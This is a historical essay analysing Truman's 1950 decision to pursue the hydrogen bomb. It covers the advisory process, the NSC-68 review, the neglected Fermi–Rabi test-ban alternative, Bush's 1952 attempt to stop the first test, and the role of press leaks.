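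The exclusion also affected the substance of the review. Lilienthal had complained that nobody outside the Pentagon could test the military's assumptions. Now the Defense Department would be one of two reviewers of its own strategy, while Lilienthal's civilian agency was left out.

### Seven minutes with Truman

Johnson had an appointment with Truman at 12:30 and suggested that the committee use it, because pressure from Congress made the decision urgent. Truman received the three members, with Souers and Lay, at about 12:35. Acheson handed him the recommendation and said that Lilienthal had some comments. Truman knew what they would be and said he thought the United States should never use these weapons, but that the Russians' behavior left no choice except to make them.

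Lilienthal began to summarize what he had told the committee. He said that the announcement, however carefully worded, would confirm the belief that atomic weapons were the country's first line of defense. Truman interrupted him, saying that they could have examined the issues quietly if Senator Edwin Johnson had not talked about the bomb on television, but that there was now so much excitement that he had to go ahead. The group left before 12:45. Bundy writes in The New York Review of Books that the meeting lasted seven minutes and that Truman did not read the supporting analysis.

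In a better-known version of the meeting, Truman asks, "Can the Russians do it?", everyone nods, and he says that in that case there is no choice. Bundy traces this version to Arneson, who was at the morning meeting but did not go in to see Truman. Bundy thinks Arneson probably heard it from Acheson almost immediately afterward. Arneson published his second-hand account in 1969, nineteen years after the event.

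Lilienthal was in the room, and Hewlett and Duncan's account, in which Truman does not ask whether the Soviet Union could build the weapon, is the better evidence for what he said. This does not prove that Arneson's version is false. Lilienthal might have left out the question because its answer seemed obvious to him, since he and the other four commissioners had agreed in November that the Soviet Union could probably build the weapon. For the same reason, nobody who went in with Acheson was likely to answer no, so Truman would have learned little by asking.

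The two versions give Truman different reasons for the decision, though in both he says he has no choice. In Arneson's, the decision follows from what Soviet scientists could do. In the other, Truman blames Soviet behavior and then the publicity at home, which had left him no time to consider the matter quietly. The second explanation makes the process look worse, so an official defending the decision years later would have had less reason to preserve it.

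Truman had made up his mind before the meeting. According to Bundy, the Chiefs' paper had persuaded him by 19 January, and he had sent word to Acheson that he wanted an early report because public discussion was spreading. The paper was largely a critique of the GAC's position, and Lilienthal asked permission to show it to Oppenheimer and the rest of the GAC. On 23 January Lay replied that Truman regarded it as confidential advice, which Lilienthal could show only to his fellow commissioners. The refusal suggests that Truman was no longer weighing the scientists' case, since he would otherwise have had good reason to want their answer.

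The GAC was in Washington for a regular meeting on the day of the decision. Shortly before three o'clock, after the White House had announced the decision, Lilienthal came in and told the members. Some members thought they should resign. By then General McCormack had telegraphed Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, to begin the laboratory's 1950 program without waiting for formal approval.

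### From feasibility to production

In his letter to Lilienthal of 31 January, Truman (1950) directed the AEC to determine whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible. The AEC and the Defense Department would jointly decide the scale and pace of the work. Truman would announce that the work was continuing, and nobody was to release any more official information about it without his approval. The public text, the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), reported only that he had told the AEC "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb, and like the letter it did not mention production.

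Within two days, the two agencies disagreed about what the letter meant. On 2 February, LeBaron told the commissioners that they should make more tritium than the tests required, so that enough would be left to build a weapon at once if a test succeeded. Sumner Pike, who was taking over from Lilienthal, asked whether the military had established a requirement for the weapon. LeBaron said it had not, because the Pentagon was waiting for the AEC to estimate the money, people and materials needed. But the AEC's staff could not plan production until the military told them how much it wanted.

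The AEC gave way first. On 10 February Pike told the Joint Committee that the commission was planning to produce more than the tests would need, which Hewlett and Duncan say slightly stretched its assignment. McCormack called the program vigorous but "somewhat short of flat out". Some committee members worried about going too fast. Chet Holifield, who had wanted to press Truman for a decision, warned the AEC not to neglect fission bombs or the problem of delivery in its zeal for the Super.

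Bradbury told the Military Liaison Committee on 23 February that he thought people working on the atomic bomb in 1940 had been surer of success than those now setting out to build a hydrogen bomb. Los Alamos was the country's only atomic weapons laboratory, and if it concentrated on the Super it might miss other promising ideas. He felt that only a near-term need for the hydrogen bomb could justify this risk. LeBaron was pleased with the visit and announced that the laboratory had "sold a program".

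The next day Louis Johnson asked Truman for an "all-out program" because of the alarm over Klaus Fuchs. LeBaron had asked two generals, Kenneth Nichols and Herbert Loper, to assess what Fuchs could have given away, and they concluded that his information could significantly increase Soviet capabilities. Johnson sent their appraisal to the White House with a recommendation from the Joint Chiefs. Truman turned to the Special Committee again, with Smyth now representing the AEC.

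On 1 March Smyth told the committee's staff that the AEC was moving as fast as it could. He knew of no recent intelligence that called for a change in the program, and nobody at the AEC or on the liaison committee had suggested a way to speed it up. But he wanted Truman to clear up the ambiguity in the January letter by making the AEC explicitly responsible for preparing to produce the weapon. Smyth had advised against developing the Super in November, but he proposed this order because his agency had to know what it was supposed to do.

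Truman accepted the committee's report on 10 March. He instructed the AEC to prepare for quantity production of hydrogen bomb materials, approved a test of the principles and made the work more urgent. The AEC and the Defense Department were to work out how much tritium capacity the country needed and how many fission bombs it would have to give up to get it. The committee had warned Truman in the report that success was not certain and that the essential tests could not be held sooner. If the tests failed, the new plants could make material for fission bombs.

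Bundy describes the March order as a call for an all-out effort that removed any uncertainty about what Truman had decided. This fairly describes Truman's intentions, but the order's practical effect was on production, because the AEC was already pursuing the research as fast as it knew how. Truman had therefore decided the production question, which Arneson's deleted recommendation would have deferred, 38 days after the deletion and four weeks before the reviewers finished.

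### How the review became NSC-68

The order for the review required the secretaries of State and Defense to re-examine the country's "objectives in peace and war" and their effect on its strategic plans, in light of the Soviet Union's probable atomic bombs and possible hydrogen bombs. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950) reproduces this text as its terms of reference.

Souers, like Lilienthal, had wanted such a study. He had proposed a general report on American security objectives, and the National Security Council ordered one on 5 January, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*. Some kind of review would therefore probably have taken place even without the argument over the Super. The Special Committee added the instruction to consider Soviet nuclear weapons, and the Super made the work urgent.

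Nitze led the drafting of *United States Objectives and Programs for National Security* (1950), better known as NSC-68. He and his colleagues considered continuing with current policies, withdrawing into isolation and going to war. They rejected all three in favor of a rapid build-up of political, economic and military strength in the non-communist world. They expected no lasting relief from the crisis until the nature of the Soviet system changed. NSC-68 provided the reasoning for a vast military expansion, and Acheson said its purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind" of the government. Bundy notes the irony that it grew out of a study Lilienthal had hoped to use to block immediate action.

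The drafters did discuss some of what Lilienthal had wanted examined. On the afternoon of 10 March, the day Truman approved preparations for production, they met with two consultants who had read most of the draft, Smyth and Rockefeller Foundation president Chester Barnard. The State Department's *Record of the Meeting of the State–Defense Policy Review Group* (1950) shows that Smyth saw no harm in trying to negotiate with the Soviet Union first, even if everyone expected the talks to fail, because failure would make the situation clear to Americans. Nitze answered that he wanted talks to succeed and thought they would only if the United States could "lead from strength".

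Nitze also raised the idea of a moratorium on atomic progress. Smyth thought the idea had gained merit with the arrival of the hydrogen bomb, since both countries would give up future possibilities for a time to get control. Nitze thought any agreement was unlikely, but he also worried that a continued buildup of force by both sides might not deter a war, and that the United States might lose most of its freedoms as it gradually became a "garrison state". He concluded that the country had to arm and look for an agreement at the same time.

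This discussion was more open than the Special Committee's had been, and it might have been useful in December, but by 10 March it could not affect the production order. Smyth's presence also shows how weak the legal reason for excluding the AEC had been. He testified before the Joint Committee that same day about the scientists joining the work at Los Alamos. The State and Defense departments were apparently willing to let a commissioner read their drafts, despite his duty to Congress, as long as he came as a consultant and not as a member.

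### Did Truman decide without choosing?

The best-known interpretation of these events is the political scientist Warner Schilling's *The H-Bomb Decision: How to Decide without Actually Choosing* (1961). Schilling argued that Truman took the smallest step that would satisfy the people pressing him, and so kept his other options open. Bradley had made a similar case at the Special Committee's December meeting, when he assured Lilienthal that going ahead with the Super would not rule out a move toward peace.

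The January letter fits this interpretation well, since it set no schedule or number of bombs and left others to work out the scale of the effort. McMahon had asked for a crash program and did not get one that day. Even after the March order, the AEC avoided committing itself entirely to the hydrogen bomb. When it compared reactor designs that spring, it wanted one that would make plutonium efficiently in case the thermonuclear effort failed. Most of the money would therefore have bought something useful even if Truman had later given up the Super.

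Lilienthal believed that going ahead would close off the alternatives. He told Acheson on 26 January that the directive would confirm a wrong policy and support the myth that weapons of mass destruction provided security. Manley had put the problem more precisely in mid-December, when he asked Lilienthal whether the committee was deciding to develop the Super or to build it, and whether a country that had decided to develop it could avoid building it.

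The Special Committee asked in its report, in a passage the National Security Council later quoted, whether a program to determine feasibility "prejudges the more fundamental decisions" about stockpiling and using the weapon. The committee answered only that a successful test would greatly increase the pressure to produce and stockpile it. Arneson also accepted in his study paper that it would be hard to stop work on a feasible weapon while people debated what to do with it. The men who recommended the feasibility program thus expected it to make production and stockpiling more likely, but not inevitable.

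The pressure to produce the weapon came sooner than they had predicted. It arose from a spy case within four weeks, before any successful test, when nobody knew whether the bomb would work. The calculations of 1950 then cast doubt on the existing design. A government that only wanted to know whether the weapon was feasible could have taken this as a provisional answer, but Los Alamos kept looking for another design under Truman's order.

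A further problem with Schilling's account is that the January order was not the smallest step available. Arneson's draft contained a smaller one, which would have permitted the same research but postponed production until the review was complete. The Special Committee had this provision in writing on the morning of 31 January and struck it out. Truman could still refuse production later, but his advisers had removed the one provision that would have made him consider the question before the pressure built up again.

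Lilienthal's view also goes too far. The January letter did not prevent the reviewers from recommending a moratorium, and Smyth and Nitze discussed one. Nitze doubted that any agreement could be reached, and he would probably have doubted it just as much if Truman had made no decision. The January order did not create the distrust of the Soviet Union that runs through NSC-68. Lilienthal certainly lost the chance to have the review affect the decision, but he had little evidence that a review by these departments would have supported his position.

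The January order left room for argument about the size of the program. Some time before the first full-scale test, William Foster, the acting Secretary of Defense, wrote *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, which asked Acheson and the AEC's new chairman, Gordon Dean, to reconvene the Special Committee. Foster agreed that the existing program satisfied Truman's directive on feasibility, but he wanted to expand it because the weapon now seemed likely to work. He wrote that about a hundred bombs that aircraft or missiles could readily deliver would be of the greatest military significance, and that it would be disastrous if the Soviet Union had them first.

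The fact that Foster had to ask supports Schilling, since it means that Truman had not settled everything in 1950. But Foster repeated the old reasons, writing that the United States could only assume that the Russians were as far along as it was, and attaching the memorandum that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had written in November 1949. Stopping had meanwhile become much harder. Early in 1952 Vannevar Bush privately told Acheson that the last chance to prevent these weapons would end with the first true test, and urged him not to miss it. Acheson would not try to change the plan, because he thought its technical success and political support had made it irresistible.

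## Arguments left out or left unexamined

In October 1949, Fermi and Rabi proposed that the United States and other countries promise not to build the hydrogen bomb. They expected American instruments to detect any test that broke the promise. Truman's advisers never studied this idea before he decided, but that alone does not show that someone suppressed it. Bush revived the idea in 1952, when he warned Acheson that the last chance to prevent hydrogen bombs was about to pass.

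An argument can be "suppressed" in several senses. It may not have reached Truman in time, either because someone held it back or because nobody passed it on. It may have reached him without anyone studying it. Or he may have heard it and rejected it, in which case he may have been wrong, but his advisers had done their job. Keeping arguments from the public is a separate matter, since officials can still weigh them carefully among themselves.

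| Argument | Did it reach Truman by 31 January 1950? | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| The GAC majority's unconditional renunciation | Yes | He rejected it |
| Lilienthal's review before any decision | Yes, though Truman cut him short | He rejected it |
| The Fermi–Rabi pledge | Yes, in one sentence and an appendix | Nobody studied it |
| Dean and Strauss's secret approach to Moscow | Yes | Nobody tried it |
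| Kennan's case against using nuclear weapons first | No | His paper went to Acheson too late |
| The GAC's answer to the Joint Chiefs' January paper | No | Truman would not let the members see the paper |
| Seaborg's leaning toward the bomb | Not through the GAC or the AEC | Neither body reported it |

### How a test ban could have worked without inspectors

In 1946 the United States had proposed an elaborate international authority to control atomic energy, and the Soviet Union had rejected the idea more and more sharply. Fermi and Rabi asked for much less. In their minority annex to the General Advisory Committee's report, they wrote that "even without control machinery" available physical means would very probably detect a rival whose work had reached the point of a test.

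They were confident because only an explosion could show whether a hydrogen bomb worked, and the wind would carry its radioactive debris across borders, as it had carried debris from the much weaker bomb the Soviet Union exploded in August. A government could break its promise in the laboratory, but it could not test a bomb without a serious risk of discovery.

If the instruments found such debris, the United States could resume its own work, and its fission bombs would protect it in the meantime. The harm from being cheated would therefore be a delay. Galison and Bernstein call the proposal a middle way between the GAC majority's refusal and the program Lawrence and Teller wanted.

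McGeorge Bundy developed the idea in his 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books. He imagined the United States offering a thermonuclear test ban, under which neither government would set off a fusion explosion large enough to spread debris through the atmosphere, though theoretical studies could continue. Bundy thought that one more discussion could have turned the minority annex into such a plan, and that only "analysis and draftsmanship" separated the two.

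This understates the difference, because Fermi and Rabi's pledge covered the development and construction of the weapon, most of which no outsider could see. A test ban would have been much easier to check, since it would have forbidden only tests, which instruments could detect. It would also have given the bomb's supporters part of what they wanted, because Los Alamos could have continued its calculations. But it would have left both countries closer to a weapon if the agreement broke down.

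A ban would also have had to specify which explosions it covered. A ban on all fusion would have stopped the booster, which even the GAC favored, while exempting the booster would have required a limit that both sides could measure. Yield alone would not have been enough, because the American fission bomb King released more energy than the Soviet Layer Cake. Analysts would have had to examine the debris to tell the two kinds of bomb apart.

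Nobody asked whether the United States could tell a small fusion test from a large fission one. In 1949 the AEC's commissioners wrote only that they believed they could detect the first Soviet explosion "of this type". The United States could probably have learned to tell the two apart. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) reports that British scientists worked out the key to the hydrogen bomb from the debris of the Soviet test of 1955, though that test came six years later and involved a true two-stage bomb.

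### Why the ban had to come before the first test

Bundy argued that a ban could prevent hydrogen bombs only if it took effect before anyone had one. A successful test gives a country knowledge that no treaty can take away. It also makes a ban a bad deal for the other side, which would have to promise never to learn what its rival already knew.

His phrase "then or never" is slightly too strong. Mike, the device the Americans tested in November 1952, proved the principle but was too heavy to use as a weapon, so a ban in 1953 might have left them without a proven bomb. But Soviet leaders would have had little reason to sign it.

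By 1954 a ban could no longer serve its original purpose. After the Bravo test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and set off protests around the world, President Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, seriously considered a moratorium on testing. They hoped to repair the American reputation but did not intend to give up the hydrogen bomb. Galison and Bernstein report that Eisenhower dropped the idea in June, after the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Chiefs and Strauss opposed it. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union did ban atmospheric tests without providing for inspectors, and the ban had held for almost twenty years when Bundy wrote. It showed that such an agreement could last, though by then both countries had large numbers of hydrogen bombs.

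### What Truman actually received

Bundy's main charge was that Truman faced a false choice between renouncing the weapon and building it as fast as possible. He wrote in The New York Review of Books that quite different courses were available and that "no one presented them to the president". The Atomic Energy Commission's memorandum to Truman of 9 November 1949 shows that this is only partly true.

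In their memorandum to Truman, the commissioners said in one sentence that two GAC members wanted him to renounce the weapon only if the Soviet Union promised to do the same. They also attached the GAC's advice as an appendix. Truman passed the memorandum on to Acheson on 14 November, so both men had the proposal about two weeks after Fermi and Rabi wrote it.

They did not have an explanation of how the pledge could work. The sentence about it did not mention detection, so the pledge looked like a bare exchange of promises with Stalin. Elsewhere in the same memorandum, the commissioners listed as technical premises that probably nothing short of making a bomb would settle whether it worked, and that the United States could detect the first Soviet test. A reader who combined these premises with the pledge would have had the outline of Bundy's test ban. None of the five commissioners combined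 them for Truman, and none adopted the pledge, not even Smyth, who wanted new negotiations.

Truman received the objection to the pledge in plain words from Karl Compton, a former president of MIT who chaired the Defense Department's Research and Development Board. Compton wrote to him on the same day as the AEC and, according to Galison and Bernstein, argued that the Soviets could not be trusted and that it was foolish to abstain without inspection. Fermi and Rabi had an answer to this, but it was available to Truman only in an appendix.

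Bundy's claim therefore holds for a worked-out test ban but not for the proposal behind it. He also found no evidence that Acheson ever studied the proposal, which is surprising because Acheson had himself suggested a moratorium on 3 November. Acheson was open to such an agreement in principle, but he did not have his staff work out how the United States could verify one.

The same memorandum contained another alternative, Dean and Strauss's proposal to approach the Soviet government secretly. In Dean's version, the United States would describe the weapon's destructive effects, say it did not wish to develop such a weapon, and propose immediate talks on controlling all weapons of mass destruction. The commissioners had agreed that discussing the bomb in general terms, among diplomats or in public, would give away no secrets.

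This plan was politically safer than the Fermi–Rabi pledge, since nobody could accuse Strauss of being soft on the Soviet Union. But it was more ambitious. Controls on every weapon of mass destruction would have reopened the question of inspection, on which talks had failed for three years. Strauss seems to have expected little from the plan, judging by his letter to Truman of 25 November. Bundy writes that no representative of either government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative to building the bomb.

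By mid-November, according to Manley's diary, McMahon favored some form of ultimatum under which the United States might attack if the Soviet Union tried to develop the hydrogen bomb. Checking Soviet compliance would have required the same instruments as a test ban, but the political risks would have been very different.

### Kennan's paper and the question of first use

Kennan, who objected to the hydrogen bomb, thought it raised basic strategic and moral questions about American war plans, which assumed that the United States might use nuclear weapons before an enemy did. This policy directly affected the case for building the bomb. If the country kept nuclear weapons only to deter or answer a nuclear attack, it needed enough of them to retaliate, and the GAC had argued that fission bombs were sufficient for that. If it meant to use them to stop a Soviet army in Europe, a more powerful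 bomb might seem worth having.

Acheson asked Kennan for advice that autumn, and Kennan consulted Oppenheimer. Galison and Bernstein cite a draft addressed to Acheson and dated 18 November 1949. But according to The New York Review of Books, the paper in which Kennan developed his argument went to Acheson only after Truman had made up his mind. Bundy says Truman had done so by 19 January, so about two months may have passed between the draft and the delivery. Bundy does not suggest that anyone held the paper back. Acheson could have learned Kennan's views in conversation, but the full argument reached him too late to change his advice.

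Nobody proposed a policy of no first use to Truman. He might have listened, since he said on 31 January that the United States should never use these weapons. But that remark is weak evidence, because ten months later, when Chinese troops were driving back the United Nations forces in Korea, he implied in public that he might use atomic bombs there.

No first use had some support in the State Department even after the decision. Nitze, who wanted to go ahead with the Super, thought early in 1950 that the department should probably press for it. The armed services were convinced that they needed a nuclear superiority they could use, and the proposal disappeared before the end of the winter. Kennan's paper could not have removed another difficulty even if it had arrived sooner, because Bradley saw no military alternative to atomic weapons for defending Western Europe. To give up first use, Truman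 would have had to pay for much larger conventional forces or accept a greater risk of losing Europe.

Bundy thinks that attention to no first use distracted people from the Fermi–Rabi proposal. But the two ideas could have supported each other, because a government that planned to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation would have had less to lose by agreeing to stop at fission bombs.

### Seaborg's letter

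The GAC's report opposing the bomb also did not mention Seaborg's letter to Oppenheimer of 14 October. In it, Seaborg deplored the prospect of a tremendous effort on the Super but could not conclude that the country should hold back. In his covering letter, Oppenheimer told Lilienthal only that Seaborg had missed the meeting because he was in Europe.

Like the earlier document, the AEC's memorandum did not mention that Seaborg leaned toward the bomb. In the surviving copy, someone has typed an addition to a footnote saying that he missed the meeting.

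Whether the other members knew about the letter is disputed. Galison and Bernstein write that Oppenheimer might have read it out or shown it to some of them before the meeting formally began. Part of their evidence is a 1986 interview with Cyril Smith, thirty-seven years after the meeting. If Oppenheimer did share the letter, the whole committee is responsible for leaving Seaborg's view out of the report; otherwise, he kept a dissenting opinion from his colleagues as well as from the government.

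Galison and Bernstein believe that Seaborg's letter was too weakly worded to have changed any opinions at the meeting. This is probably true, given how much firmer Conant was. Seaborg said in 1976 that he had used a conciliatory tone to persuade Oppenheimer, which implies that he supported the bomb more strongly than the letter suggests. But by then he knew the outcome, and the letter is better evidence of what he was willing to say at the time. The omission hardly affected Truman's decision, since he sided with Seaborg anyway, but it made the scientists' advice look more united than it was.

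### Why nobody studied the proposal

Bundy offers several reasons for the neglect of the Fermi–Rabi idea of a test ban, and narrow staff work is the easiest to document. The Special Committee's working group produced no study of the idea. A test ban would have required bomb designers, the people who ran the detection flights and those who negotiated with Moscow to work together, but each member of the group represented a single agency.

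Secrecy did less to keep Fermi and Rabi's proposal from being examined than one might expect. It kept them from explaining the proposal in public and left the lobbying to people who wanted the bomb, but Truman and Acheson had the proposal in writing and could have called in either man at any time. Secrecy did more damage by rushing the decision. Truman wanted to decide before a public debate could develop, so he needed an answer in January, however little his staff had done.

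Bundy also blames what he calls polarization, meaning that the participants came to see one another as enemies and let this govern their view of the decision. Lilienthal disliked Strauss so much that he did not look for a middle ground. Oppenheimer certainly understood the conditional pledge, since he signed the report that set it beside the majority's view, but he sided with Conant. He had also planned to appeal directly to Truman against the bomb, but Galison and Bernstein write that he apparently gave up this plan after a discouraging talk with Acheson, so the scientist best placed to explain the alternatives to the President did not try. A later article in The New York Review of Books calls the Fermi–Rabi proposal the "neglected alternative" and notes that both Oppenheimer's side and Teller's disregarded it.

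Conant shows how an opponent of the bomb could overlook a bargain with Moscow. He wanted conscription and stronger conventional forces as a better way to resist Stalin, so he was unlikely to spend much time on an agreement with the Soviets.

Bundy considers distrust of the Soviet Union the strongest cause. Acheson, Lilienthal and Oppenheimer had all helped write the American control plan of 1946 and had watched Soviet diplomats reject it. They also knew how dangerous it was to appear soft on inspection. Critics of the administration were asking who had lost China, and in January 1950 Alger Hiss, a former State Department official accused of spying for the Soviet Union, was convicted of perjury.

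Distrust explains why officials expected any offer to fail, but it does not fully explain why they ignored this one, because a test ban is designed for a partner one does not trust. They seem to have assumed that every agreement would need inspectors, as the 1946 plan did, and no one in high office told them otherwise. The proposal's lack of a sponsor may therefore have mattered most. McMahon, the Joint Chiefs and Lilienthal each pressed a position on the President, while Fermi and Rabi, who had proposed the pledge, went home.

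### Bush's attempt to stop the first test

Bush had worried about the hydrogen bomb longer than almost anyone in Washington. In September 1944 he and Conant had cited the prospect of such a weapon as a reason to approach the Soviet Union about international control before the war ended. Roosevelt and his Secretary of War kept the secret instead. By 1952 the Teller–Ulam design had made a working hydrogen bomb likely, and the AEC had scheduled a full-scale test for the autumn.

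That spring Acheson set up a panel of consultants on disarmament. Its members were Bush, Oppenheimer, Allen Dulles of the CIA, and two men from outside the weapons program, John Dickey of Dartmouth College and Joseph Johnson of the Carnegie Endowment. According to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), Bush suggested on 6 May that the United States offer not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union gave the same assurance. The government would then learn, without inspecting Soviet territory, whether Soviet leaders kept their word. He stressed that this was an illustration, not a firm proposal.

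John Ferguson of the Policy Planning Staff objected that the United States was telling the United Nations that disclosure and verification had to come first in any disarmament agreement. If it now offered a ban without inspectors, he said, many people would conclude that inspection was not essential. This objection was stronger than a general appeal to Soviet bad faith because it applied even if the Soviet Union kept its promise. But Ferguson did not distinguish a test, which planes could detect from thousands of miles away, from a hidden stock of weapons, which only inspectors could find. Those at the meeting agreed that Bush's idea deserved careful study, along with Dulles's suggestions that each side open a single factory to a neutral commission and that each invite the other to watch its next atomic test.

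The panel then argued for postponing the autumn test and banning all thermonuclear tests. It reasoned that nobody could develop the weapon without testing it, and that the United States would be safer if nobody developed it. The panel found no support in Washington. Even Smyth, who had opposed the Super in 1949, was now sketching ways to exploit the test for psychological effect. In a September 1952 paper, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (1952), the State Department held that it should avoid "appearing to suppress any report the Panel may make".

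In 1952 Acheson heard the case for a test ban and rejected it, but the case did not reach Truman. Bundy writes that nobody ever asked the President to delay the test for this purpose. Truman did hear a separate suggestion, to wait until after the presidential election, and historians disagree about how he took it. Bundy says Truman saw it as an attempt to let politics affect national security. Galison and Bernstein say he tried to arrange a short delay to keep the bomb out of the campaign, and gave up when the AEC's advisers told him that even this would be too wasteful. Their version is probably better, because they wrote later and could cite Gordon Dean's published papers. The test went ahead on 1 November, three days before the vote.

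Bundy took part in this episode as the panel's executive secretary. *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy* (Bundy, July 1952) enclosed the minutes of the panel's June meeting. His essay of thirty years later does not mention this role, and it names Bush as the only man after Fermi and Rabi who grasped the need for a ban and acted vigorously on it. This is unfair to the rest of the panel, and particularly to Oppenheimer. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that his accusers in 1954 held it against him that he and Bush had urged Acheson to delay the test.

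### Whether Stalin would have refused or cheated

Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have accepted a test ban promptly, or that a ban would have prevented hydrogen bombs permanently. There are strong reasons to think Stalin would have refused. Sakharov thought Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick. A ban would also have preserved the American advantage, since the United States had a large stock of fission bombs and the Soviet Union had barely begun to make them. In October 1949 Lawrence and Alvarez told McMahon that the Soviet Union would find it hard to catch up in ordinary atomic bombs and so had every reason to concentrate on the Super. If they were right, Stalin would have given up his best chance of matching the United States by accepting a ban.

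On the other hand, a test ban would have required less of Stalin than any earlier American proposal. It would not have required foreigners on Soviet soil, and it would have stopped a rival with a head start. The Soviet government had not yet ordered the development of a hydrogen bomb in the autumn of 1949, so Stalin would not have had to cancel a program he had already committed to. These are reasons for making the offer and seeing how he responded, though they are not evidence that he would have accepted.

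Stalin might also have signed and then cheated. Soviet physicists could have finished their calculations, prepared a device in secret and tested it when they chose. York's comparison of the two programs suggests that this would have put the United States only a few months behind at worst, and that its fission bombs could have protected it in the meantime. But York assumed that American theorists would keep working at the old pace. A ban might have made this difficult, because physicists would have had little reason to work at a laboratory that could not test its designs, while Stalin could order his scientists to continue.

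An outright Soviet refusal would have done the United States much less harm. The program had lost little time during the months of deliberation, and a proposal with a deadline need not have delayed it much longer. The government might even have gained support at home. In a poll taken between 28 January and 2 February 1950, 73 percent favored building the bomb and 18 percent opposed it, but about half preferred to try for an agreement with the Soviet Union first. The poll did not measure support for a ban without inspectors, which McMahon and others would have attacked. Dean had already planned for the Kremlin turning down his own secret approach. He wanted the government to publish a white paper describing its efforts and then go ahead with the bomb.

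## What Congress and the public were told

Dean's white paper was one of several plans inside the government for telling Americans about the hydrogen bomb. The plans differed over which facts had to stay secret. Technical secrets concerned how to build the weapon, such as how to ignite it and how much tritium it needed. Policy secrets included the fact that Truman had a decision to make, who was advising him and what they had said.

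Leaked technical details could have saved Soviet designers time. News of the policy debate could have been useful to Moscow too, since a high-level Soviet committee took up the hydrogen bomb within four days of Truman's announcement. But Americans could form an opinion about the weapon without knowing how to build one, and they had to know that the government was about to decide in order to express that opinion in time.

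### What Truman's advisers wanted to publish

In its October report, the General Advisory Committee recommended declassifying enough about the Super for a public statement of policy. The statement could name deuterium as the main source of energy, describe the destruction the bomb would cause, and explain that the bomb had no known peaceful use and that nobody could explore it fully without building and exploding one. It did not need to mention tritium or the means of ignition. The committee also wanted the statement to express a wish not to develop the bomb.

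All five commissioners of the Atomic Energy Commission, both supporters and opponents of the Super, told Truman that "no secrets will be released by general discussion" because the principles were so well known. The Austrian physicist Hans Thirring had indeed described a bomb in which plutonium would ignite deuterium or a compound of lithium and hydrogen, in a book published in Vienna in 1946. *The Hydrogen Bomb and International Control* (1950), a study by the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, reprints Thirring's chapter and an article that quotes Oppenheimer hinting in 1945 at weapons suited only to very large targets, such as greater New York.

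The commissioners thought public discussion was unavoidable, necessary and desirable. A full program would visibly change the country's research effort and would need the support of scientists and the nation. So many people knew of the Super that Truman could hardly hide a decision against it either. The public had taken the news of the Soviet test well when he announced it himself, which the commissioners saw as a precedent. They warned that if he did not state the essential facts soon, people would base their arguments on leaks, guesses and inflammatory speeches.

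None of the five Atomic Energy Commissioners asked Truman to hold a public debate before he decided. Lilienthal, Pike and Smyth wanted him to decide against the weapon and then announce his decision. Dean and Strauss wanted to try secret diplomacy first and, if that failed, to announce the program. Smyth wrote that the decision "cannot and should not be secret" and hoped for a vigorous discussion, but he thought it would go better if Truman had already decided not to build the weapon.

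In their November memorandum, the Joint Chiefs of Staff called any decision about developing the hydrogen bomb, and any finding about its feasibility, "a military secret of the highest classification". Taken literally, this covered even a decision not to build it. They thought it should be possible to keep such a secret, although the bomb had already been on the front page of the *Washington Post*.

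### How Senator Johnson gave the secret away

On 1 November, Senator Edwin Johnson spoke on *Court of Current Issues*, a television program that staged debates as trials. The question that evening was whether there was too much secrecy in the atomic program, and Johnson appeared as a witness for the view that there was not. Wellerstein has published the transcript, which a monitoring company made for the AEC.

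Michael Amrine, a science journalist playing one of the lawyers, asked Johnson why the United States should still hide its work on reactors from the Soviet Union, which evidently knew how to build them. Johnson answered that the real secret was a "superbomb". He said American scientists had been trying since Hiroshima to make one with a thousand times the effect of the Nagasaki bomb, and that they were anxious to tell the world this secret.

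Johnson gave away other secrets in the same answer. He said the Soviet bomb had used plutonium, which suggested the United States had analyzed its debris. He also claimed that American scientists already had a bomb six times as effective as the Nagasaki bomb, which exaggerated what was in the stockpile. Wellerstein thinks Johnson may have leaked the project on purpose, but that the transcript reads more like a rambling attempt to win an argument.

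Johnson revealed that the project existed, but he did not say that Truman had to decide about it or that the government's scientific advisers opposed it. The *Post* reporter Alfred Friendly wrote his story on 18 November under a headline about the improved atomic bomb, not the superbomb. The newspaper said it had waited more than two weeks for a transcript because the station would not release one without every participant's consent. Johnson told the *Post* he had relied on public sources and simple logic.

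Lilienthal saw Truman that day and wrote in his diary that the President was "mad as hops" and began by cursing Johnson and the Joint Committee. Truman demanded that the Joint Committee stop its leaks, and the next day he appointed the Special Committee. The timing suggests that the story hurried him, but the AEC had asked him for an early decision nine days before the story appeared.

The press covered the subject slightly more than Bundy suggests in *The New York Review of Books*, where he describes the *Post* article as a single follow-up story, after which the press left the subject alone until mid-January. The *Post* also ran an editorial on 21 November suggesting that Johnson should advocate the openness he had just practiced, and *Time* reported that Washington was full of rumors about "the hydrogen bomb". But these reports concerned the senator's blunder and the weapon's existence,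 so they gave readers little reason to think that a decision was near.

### How the leaks hurried the decision

In mid-January the brothers Joseph and Stewart Alsop, two of Washington's best-known columnists, and then James Reston of *The New York Times* published fuller accounts without taking sides. In *What of the Night?*, a report from Washington for the British magazine *The Spectator*, Waithman (1950) credits the Alsops with gradually piecing the story together after the *Post* had brought it to light, and says that other reporters then joined in.

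Truman, who called the Alsops "the sop sisters," responded to their articles by trying to settle the question before public opinion forced his decision, rather than by explaining the issue to the public. By 19 January he had asked Acheson for an early report. Bundy concludes that Truman succeeded, because he made his decision before there was a debate.

Wellerstein goes further and argues that Johnson's remark probably led Truman to make a decision at all. As evidence, he cites Truman's statement to Lilienthal on 31 January that the excitement, which Truman blamed on Johnson, had left him no alternative. But the AEC had already referred the question to Truman, McMahon was pressing for an answer, and the Joint Committee was preparing to act on its own. Truman would have had to decide fairly soon even without a leak. The leaks explain when he decided better than what he decided, since the Joint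 Chiefs' paper had already persuaded him.

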